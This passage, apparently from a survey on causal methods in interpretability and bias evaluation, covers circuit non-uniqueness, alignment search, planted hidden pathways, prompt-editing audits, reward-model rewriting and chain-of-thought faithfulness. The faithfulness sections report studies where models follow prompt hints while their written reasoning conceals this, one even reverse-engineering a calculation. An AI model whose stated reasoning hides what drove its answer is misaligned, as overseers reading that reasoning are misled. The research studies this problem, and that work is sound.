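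*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of non-uniqueness for language models as the existence of two circuits that overlap little but both perform nearly as well as the full model. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model to count how many meet this definition, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively.

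Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs, A and B, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler steps, such as these two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

An explanation of the network has to specify which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

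One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The researchers tested the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical step. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs, A and B, and can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but "A and B" if we count only activations above 1.5. The readings of connected neurons also have to fit together, which rules out many combinations, but each circuit still had 536 possible readings on average.

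The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its variables when researchers intervene on them. Testing just two algorithms for XOR gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so more examples could not have shown which explanation was right.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the choice to one either. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further.

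These toy networks are far simpler than a language model. The paper also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. It argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why. A language model must use its components for many tasks, which may rule out some explanations, but it also has far more components that could support alternative ones. The backup heads in the indirect object circuit show that trained models have at least some redundancy.

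### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The second strategy becomes even more permissive when a concept can be spread over many neurons. The usual method is *distributed alignment search* (DAS). The researcher proposes an algorithm, then trains an *alignment map* that translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables. To test the map, the researcher replaces one variable's value with its value from a second prompt, translates the result back into activations and lets the model continue. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

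Researchers normally restrict the map to linear transformations such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, a perfect map exists between practically any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. The proof needs two main conditions besides that:

- Every input produces a different activation state in each layer, so the state contains everything about the input.
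- In each layer, some state leads to each possible output.

With the first condition, the activations identify the input, so an unrestricted map can assign the algorithm's variable whatever value it should have for that input. With the second, the map can then produce a state that makes the network give the required answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm, the perfect score gives no information about how the network computes its answers.

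Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the indirect object task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible neural network as the map, the score was 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps gave more plausible results for the largest model, with scores that rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But these scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also supply some of the answer.

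The flexible maps did fail one check, scoring low when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. They still scored well on new prompts with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the problem. Sutter and colleagues think linear maps are reasonable where there is independent reason to believe that the model stores a concept linearly. In other cases, they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Some restriction is needed because the data would otherwise fit every answer, just as assumptions about error rates and independence were needed for hidden confounders.

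### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no prompt would cause. The diagonal patch described earlier did this by switching on a coordinate that was zero on both prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls the route opened by the patch a dormant parallel pathway. The paper argues for more evidence that a patched subspace is part of the model's normal computation, rather than for abandoning subspace patching altogether.

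In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov et al. define "illusion" too broadly, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their interventions.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that the underlying problem is common. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). Both states are on the edge of the disc, but the patched state, (1, 1), is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, the same thing happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.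 Grant, Han and colleagues also measured how far three popular methods, including DAS, move real models from their natural states.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues give a small example in which it is not. A network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if their total is above zero. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the two classes:

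| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer both times, but in the first case it does so only by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. If the researcher moves the patched state to the nearest point between the natural A states, unit 3 becomes inactive and the answer no longer changes. The first result therefore doesn't confirm that the researcher has found how the network represents the difference between A and B.

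As a partial repair, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with a penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the same values for the algorithm's variables. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering the score. But the penalty reduces both harmful and harmless departures from natural states, and hidden pathways may remain.

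#### Testing with planted pathways

To find out which interventions go wrong, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Running each intervention with the pathways enabled and then disabled shows whether its effect depended on them.

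Measuring how far the patched state is from the nearest natural one turned out to be nearly useless as a check. On prompts like "The king from Paris said that", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than those that succeeded by the normal route. This may be because a small change to the state is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the normal route often requires a larger one.

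Liu and Chen's own test repeats the patched run while keeping each neuron later in the network within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at recognising successes that came from the more visible kinds of pathway, which push neurons outside their usual range. It did much worse when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unnatural, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

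Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially vulnerable. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun prompts came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share below 5% and lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. They didn't try the penalty on the other models.

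In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb agreement task looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These results are reassuring about ordinary patching on simple tasks, but only for pathways that push neurons outside their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases in which every neuron stayed in range.

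### What each kind of evidence supports

A claim about a circuit can go wrong even when the experiment behind it was sound. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often describe one kind of evidence in language that requires a stronger kind. They use Pearl's "ladder" of causation, which has three rungs, and apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it leaves open |
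|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go with refusal? | Researchers can predict refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt that tricked the model into complying, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | Whether the same change works on other prompts |

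Observation can't establish the stronger claims because of confounding. Intervention removes the confounding, but other components may produce the same effect, as the backup heads do. Joshi and colleagues recommend both noising and denoising, because showing that a component can produce a behaviour doesn't show that the component is necessary for it.

They regard most counterfactual claims as very hard to verify. Rerunning the model shows the effect of a fully specified change, but a question like "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" doesn't fully specify one. The researcher has to decide which activations amount to recognising harm and what else to hold fixed, and rerunning the model can't show whether those choices are right.

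In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. That count depends on how the team classified common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The team attributes the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and doesn't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

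### Judging a method by its use

A pragmatic reply to all these objections is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Joshi and colleagues attribute one version to Neel Nanda and others, who propose judging methods by their results on test tasks chosen so that success would mean progress towards the final goal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also takes seriously the view that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, the existence of others may not matter. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, the dispute over interpretability illusions was partly about goals, because Wu and colleagues could point out that a DAS explanation still predicts what an intervention will do.

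Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to other cases, because several internal explanations may fit the test equally well but diverge elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and activation classifiers that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that identification lets researchers know which assumption to check beforehand and what failure to expect if it is wrong.

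Whether a circuit is unique matters little to a team that wants a model to refuse fewer harmless requests. The team can change some activations and count the refusals, even if changing other components would have worked too. Uniqueness matters more when a team removes a circuit and claims that the model can no longer help with an attack. That claim covers every possible prompt, so the team needs to know that no other circuit can take over, and a good score on a sample of prompts can't establish that.

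### Choosing the variables

All these methods assume that the researcher has already defined the variables. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. People can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, with very different effects on their survival, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the weight changes. The question "Does this attention head make the model honest?" is also underspecified, because honesty could mean stating only true things, stating what the model's activations indicate is true, or admitting uncertainty. An intervention might affect one of these and not the others.

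Causal inference can't choose the variables, because a causal graph starts from a list of them. Using an algorithm to choose them still requires judgement. A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels, but researchers decided that features should be sparse, and they have to look at examples to name what each feature responds to. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones is also a judgement.

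The data also limit which variables a method can separate. Joshi and colleagues give the example of learning concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method will recover some mixture of the two, and adding more such pairs will not separate them.

This doesn't make the results arbitrary, because once researchers have fixed a definition, an experiment can still prove them wrong. But other people can check the definition only if the researchers publish it, along with how they labelled examples and what people found when they reviewed a sample. Someone with only the code could reproduce every number without knowing whether the variable called "honesty" has much to do with honesty.

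## Editing prompts to isolate one attribute

Researchers who can't see inside a model can still intervene on its prompt. In *counterfactual prompting*, they change one attribute of the text, such as a patient's gender, keep the rest the same, and treat any change in the output as the effect of that attribute. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models short descriptions of patients in pain. One described "a 38-year-old Black woman" with sudden pain in her side, vomiting and blood in her urine. Other versions changed only her race and sex. The models had to rate the pain and choose a type of painkiller.

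This design removes the confounding that affects hospital records, where patients of different groups may have different illnesses and see different doctors. Here, researchers compare each case with itself:

average effect = average of (output on the edited prompt − output on the original prompt)

Comparing a model's outputs before and after editing the prompts measures the effect of the edit on those prompts. This is the effect of race or gender only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the outputs.

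### What a name carries

Many audits change the patient's or applicant's name instead of stating a race or gender. Real documents often reveal these attributes only through a name, and a model trained to be careful about race may respond differently to an explicit label. The method comes from economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under names like Greg and Jamal.

A name is a proxy variable that carries information about more than one attribute. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, compared with none for White-coded names, and found them less familiar. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that people with Hispanic-coded names were born abroad. If a model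 scores Jamal differently from Greg, it may be responding to race, class or how common the name is.

First names also suggest a person's age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the strongest influence, followed by age, popularity and race, so a name change meant to vary only race could easily introduce one of the stronger effects.

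Researchers sometimes use human raters to check the names they put in prompts. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), a language model suggested the first names, and raters could mostly identify the intended race and gender. This check shows that the names signal the intended attributes, but it doesn't rule out that they signal others too.

### Several versions of one treatment

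A prompt can convey race in several ways, so race is a treatment with several versions, like weight loss in the earlier obesity example. "The effect of the user's race" has a single value only if every version produces the same output, a condition called *treatment variation irrelevance*.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this condition with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. Users asked three models for medical, salary or legal advice that should not depend on race. A first name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation indicated whether the user was Black or White. For dialect, the researchers compared African American English with standard English.

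For each question, the study measured how far a cue moved the answer from the answer given without any cue. These shifts had an average correlation of 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same type of cue, but only 0.66 between different types of cue indicating the same group, so the type of cue mattered more than the group. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave statistically clear racial differences in opposite directions.

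Most of these differences were small. Names and earlier conversations gave almost equal average outcomes for the two groups, and even the model with the largest dialect effects, OLMo-2, showed differences of only 4% to 8%. With up to a million prompts for a single type of cue and task, a statistical test can detect very small differences. The reversals therefore show that a single cue does not reliably indicate the direction of bias, but they do not show that the bias is large.

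Young and Matthews also compared names with explicit labels. For each combination of race and sex, they used two names on their own six cases and ten names on 50 cases written by a clinician, so that the effect of one unusual name wouldn't be mistaken for a group effect. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The differences in pain ratings were all reliably smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The opioid results were less precise, and in the first of their two studies they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. The share of responses giving the White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.

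### Comparison with an edit that should not matter

Editing even an explicit label changes a prompt's wording as well as its meaning, and models often give different answers when only the wording changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender terms in 919 medical exam questions where gender was clinically irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

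They propose judging an edit by how much it changes the output beyond a baseline, and they tried three:

- **A matched paraphrase.** Another model rewords the prompt while changing about the same share of tokens as the edit under test. This was their main baseline.
- **A fixed sentence.** They add something irrelevant, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."
- **Repeated sampling.** They run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

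Matching the size of the edit matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase went from changing 5% of the tokens to changing 60%. Few effects survived the comparison with matched paraphrases:

| Task | Models | Edits | Effects that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | DeepSeek-R1 versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters | Gender | None on the smaller model; 7.4% against 6.0% of answers changed on the larger |
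| Medical triage (MedPerturb) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Gender, uncertain language, colourful language | 5 of 120 tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model |
| Decisions about people (DiscrimEval) | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Race, gender, age | None of 14 contrasts on either model |
| Professor or nurse (Bias-in-Bios) | Qwen3 8B and 32B | Gender | A clear effect on both models |

Repeated sampling alone is a weaker check than a paraphrase baseline. In the triage experiment, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed changes larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 failed the test against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests also use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

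Researchers have to calculate the baseline in the same way as the effect. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an artefact. The effects that remained in better tests were small and appeared only in hiring, where White male names scored lowest.

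#### What a null result leaves open

Yang and colleagues caution that a null result doesn't prove there is no effect. Their medical triage data contained only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the baseline too strict.

Most of their tests also ignore the direction of the change. Suppose paraphrasing changes 14 of 100 treatment decisions, seven from "treat" to "don't treat" and seven the other way. Suppose swapping the patient's gender also changes 14, but all from "treat" to "don't treat". Both edits change the same number of decisions, but only the gender swap changes the treatment rate, lowering it by 14 percentage points.

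In the professor-or-nurse experiment, changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40% (a fall of 0.5 in the log-odds). This rarely changed the answer because the models were usually very confident. The share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases.

For DiscrimEval, Yang and colleagues used only tests that don't measure the direction of a change. Describing a person as Black rather than White raised the larger model's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the shift in the biographies. This average could reflect a consistent effect of race even though the answers changed no more in total than they did with paraphrases, so the result of zero out of 14 is weak evidence that race doesn't affect these models' answers.

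#### Subtracting the effect of wording

Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, had earlier used a related baseline to test whether models respond to a question's meaning. Starting from "What is 50 times 20?", they hid either the number 50, which changes both meaning and wording, or the word "is", which changes only the wording. Then they subtracted:

effect of meaning ≈ share of answers changed by the first edit − share changed by the second

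This is only an approximation. An exact calculation would need a prompt with the first edit's wording and the original meaning, but nobody can hide the 50 in a question and still ask for 50 times 20. Researchers can avoid this problem by patching a model's activations, but not by editing text.

### Rewriting twice

Some attributes, such as length or helpfulness, depend on the whole text, so researchers have to rewrite all of it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce answers with higher scores. A reward model meant to favour helpful answers may in fact favour long ones. (Length also affects public rankings of language models, covered in a later section.)

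The simplest way to check whether a reward model rewards an attribute is to compare the average scores of existing answers with and without it. Length can confound this comparison. Helpful answers tend to be longer, so a reward model that scored answers only on length would seem to reward helpfulness.

Reber and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of each answer and nothing else. It still made other changes, such as correcting typos, removing stray formatting codes and making the text more formal. Comparing the original with the rewrite attributes the effect of this tidying to the attribute. Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite back to the original attribute and then compare the two rewrites, both of which GPT-4o has tidied. Two of their examples show the difference:

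| Text and attribute | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with typos: starts with a vowel | −7.6 (yes) | −5.6 (no) | −5.6 (yes) | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer about computer drives: longer | 0.134 (no) | 0.174 (yes) | 0.163 (no) | +0.040 | +0.010 |

Whether a review starts with a vowel shouldn't affect its score. With one rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points, but the rewrite scored higher because it also corrected the typos. In the second example, about three quarters of the apparent benefit of length came from other changes GPT-4o made.

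#### Why the extra changes should cancel

Reber and colleagues assume that the score is a sum of two parts. One depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. The other, g, depends on features that rewriting may change by accident, such as typos. For a text that has the attribute at the start:

one rewrite: original − rewrite = effect + g(original) − g(rewrite)

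two rewrites: second rewrite − first rewrite = effect + g(second rewrite) − g(first rewrite)

The last two terms in the second line cancel on average if GPT-4o's accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. If GPT-4o instead made texts more formal when lengthening them and more casual when shortening them, the terms would not cancel, and the estimated effect of length would include the effect of formality.

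The sum also rules out interactions between the attribute and the accidental changes. If typos lower scores more in long texts than in short ones, comparing two tidied texts would give the effect of length in tidied texts, which could differ from its effect in the originals.

Some rewrite requests don't make sense for a particular text. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse it back. The final version asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". They check for such problems by reading samples, since there is no objective measure of a good rewrite.

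#### How much the estimates differ

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also measured how length affected a classifier that should respond only to sentiment. As they made the long reviews more positive, the simple comparison's estimate changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed stable.

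On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues print the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from the length experiment. For these answers, the average effect of length is 0.014 with the simple comparison, 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the full results agree in direction. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of the simple comparison.

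### From behaviour to mechanism

Editing a prompt can show that a change in the text changes the output, but not how. A name might influence advice because the model infers the user's race or class from it, or because the name appeared near certain words in the training data.

To look for evidence that the models inferred the user's race, Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess it from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for over 99% of prompts with an explicit label, but for only 9% to 36% of those with a Black-coded name, depending on the list of names. Where a model's guess predicted its advice, it was a better predictor than the race the researchers had meant to convey. But the researchers didn't manipulate the guesses directly, so some other feature of the cue may have influenced both the guess and the advice.

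OLMo-2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, even though dialect changed its advice more than the other models' advice. The dialect's vocabulary and grammar may have affected the advice directly, or the model may have used information about race that didn't appear in its guess. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to intervene between the prompt and the answer, either on the model's activations, as Vig and colleagues did, or on the reasoning it writes before answering.

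## Editing the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* comes between the prompt and the answer, so it may be a mediator. The causal graph has two paths:

prompt → written reasoning → answer

prompt → answer

The second path exists because the model can still draw on the prompt when it produces the answer. *CASE* (2026) calls reasoning *faithful* if the prompt influences the answer only through the first path. Other researchers use weaker definitions, for example that the answer changes when relevant parts of the reasoning change. People who read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing can't see any influence that takes the second path.

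Reading alone can't separate the two. The reasoning and the answer usually agree, but they would also agree if the prompt determined each of them separately, which makes the prompt a confounder. Researchers therefore hold the prompt fixed, put altered reasoning where the model's own reasoning would be, and let the model continue from there. (Some prompting methods use the reasoning to adjust for a hidden confounder instead, which the next section covers.)

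The main kinds of edit answer different questions:

| Edit | What it estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning or replace it with dots | Whether the answer depends on having this reasoning | Which part of the reasoning matters |
| Corrupt one step, cut off the rest and let the model continue | Whether an error in that step reaches the answer | If it doesn't, whether the model ignored the error or corrected it |
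| Replace the reasoning with a version that implies another answer | Whether the answer follows the new version | If it doesn't, whether the model ignored the new version or made a mistake in using it |
| Swap in reasoning from a run on another prompt | How much of the difference between the prompts the reasoning can carry | What in the reasoning carries it |

All of these test whether the text affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that this is separate from whether the text describes the model's computation. A model might solve a problem internally and then write an accurate account of how it did so, without needing that account to reach the answer.

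### When the intermediate steps fix the answer

Researchers who edit a model's ordinary reasoning often can't tell what answer the edited version should lead to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using four tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. In the chemistry task, for example, the model marks each item on a checklist as true or false, and a student's grade is the number of true items.

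The researchers tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. The researchers then changed correct structures to imply a different answer and corrected the wrong ones. In one example, a short program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. With an input of 3, the model's record of the program's variables shows y = 4, and the output is 8. The researchers changed the record to y = 7, so a model that followed it would answer 14.

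The table shows how often the answer matched the structure, averaged over the 12 models. The gap is the share of cases in which the answer matched the original structure but not the edited one, calculated before rounding:

| Task | Structure | Match before the edit | Match after the edit | Match both times | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 points |
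| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 points |
| Checking statements about a table | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 points |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of its variables | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues conclude that models treat these structures as useful context but don't reliably base their answers on them. However, part of the gap may come from mistakes in applying the rule. Suppose a model counts the true items correctly 80% of the time, both before and after an edit to the checklist. If its errors are independent, it is right before the edit and wrong after it in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, even though it never ignores an edit. In the chemistry task, the match rate fell by only about 5 points after the edit, so such mistakes could explain most of the gap.

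They can't easily explain the result for the largest Qwen model on the programming task. The model's answer matched its own record 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited record in only 16% of cases.

#### Handing the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues gave eight of the models a tool that applies the rule, so that the models didn't have to do the calculation themselves. The model only had to copy the structure into the tool, and the tool's output counted as the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were two small models on the chemistry task, with gaps of 26 and 18 points. These models may have had trouble writing the tool call correctly.

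This shows that models can usually pass on an edited structure, but it doesn't show that calculation errors caused the original gap. Because the tool has no access to the prompt, it also blocks the direct path from prompt to answer, so the gap should shrink whether the models had been miscalculating or taking a shortcut.

Model size helps separate the two explanations. In the chemistry task, models without a checklist gave the right grade only 27% of the time, so there was no easy shortcut. The three largest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points, as we would expect if larger models make fewer mistakes. In the programming task, the gap within the Qwen family grew from 13 points for the smallest model to 58 for the largest. Larger models should be better at applying the rule, but they are also better at working out the output directly from the program, which is still in the prompt. Calculation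 errors therefore probably explain much of the chemistry gap, and shortcuts much of the programming gap.

A model that rejects an impossible record could also be acting sensibly, since y can't be 7 if the input is 3. Somov and colleagues told the models that somebody might have altered the structure and that they should follow it even against common sense. For the largest Qwen model, this raised the share of cases that matched both times from 70% to 86% in the chemistry task. It made almost no difference in the programming task.

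Training worked better than instructions, but not on every task. Somov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer answers that follow the edited structure. The share that matched both times rose from 52% to 73% for chemistry and from 30% to 37% for programs. For factual claims it stayed at about 30%, although the model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. Somov and colleagues take this to mean that disrupting a right answer is easier than repairing a wrong one. But they introduced errors only where the model's structure was right and corrected it only where it was wrong. The cases where it was wrong were probably harder, which could explain some of the difference.

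### Reasoning that carries a hint without mentioning it

An older test puts a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checks whether the written reasoning shows that the model used it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review evidence that models often follow such hints but that their written reasoning almost never shows this. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that the calculation would end at 4.

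Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting the hint makes the account incomplete but doesn't show that the reasoning had no influence on the answer. They used three kinds of hint: a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, the answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the answer.

The table shows the results for the model Gemma-3-4B on 2,376 school science questions. The last column counts the cases in which replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer:

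| Hint | Model switched to the hinted answer | Reasoning did not admit the hint's influence | Answer then changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 1,427 | 1,181 (83%) | 531 (45%) |
| Metadata | 2,282 | 2,272 (almost 100%) | 427 (19%) |
| Black squares | 69 | 69 (100%) | 34 (49%) |

The usual test would classify the reasoning for every answer in the third column as unfaithful, yet under two of the hints nearly half of those answers depended on it. The results varied even more in larger models. Removing the reasoning changed 47 of 65 such answers from Qwen-3-32B under the black squares hint, but only 1 of 471 from Llama-3.3-70B under the metadata hint.

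#### Direct and indirect effects

To see how much of a hint's effect the reasoning can carry, Zaman and Srivastava swapped reasoning between runs. Let x be the prompt without the hint and c the reasoning it produces, and let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with the hint. With p for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

They call the second quantity the "natural indirect effect". It is the pure version because the prompt stays at its baseline, without the hint, so it measures how much the reasoning alone could change the answer. The total version would measure how much less likely the hinted answer becomes if the hint stays in the prompt and only the reasoning returns to its baseline.

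Zaman and Srivastava kept only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three smaller models on all three question sets, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The direct and indirect effects were often about the same size, but the direct effect was larger for Gemma on two question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares.

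The indirect effect was instead negative for Qwen-3-32B with the metadata hint. On both question sets tested, the reasoning it wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed.

In some of their examples, a hint affects the model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. One question is about the kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model reasons that the path must be complete and answers "closed". With a metadata hint for "open", it writes that the path must be "unobstructed" and concludes that it must be open. A reader could spot the bad argument but wouldn't learn that the hint caused it.

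In the examples, the hinted reasoning ends by stating the hinted answer. If the swapped text included that line, the model could have copied the answer from it without using the argument, which would inflate the indirect effect. Removing the line before the swap would test this.

#### Sampling more than once

If a model omits the hint only because its explanation is compressed, other responses to the same question might mention it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint's influence. For Gemma with the professor hint, that chance reached almost 90% at k = 16. With the metadata and black squares hints, more samples made little difference for most models.

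Even a model that admits the hint in only 10% of its responses will admit it at least once in 16 independent attempts 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance admissions should produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But a hint that the model admits in one response out of 1,000 would also produce an almost flat curve, so the curves alone can't show whether the admissions are due to chance.

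### How difficulty changes the results

Jia and Mu tested whether the written steps matter more when a problem is hard for the model. They kept problems that the model had solved in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For example, they changed "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" to 7 apples and a total of 12. The model could ignore the change, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer.

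The table shows how often each model followed the error, with its normal accuracy in brackets:

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

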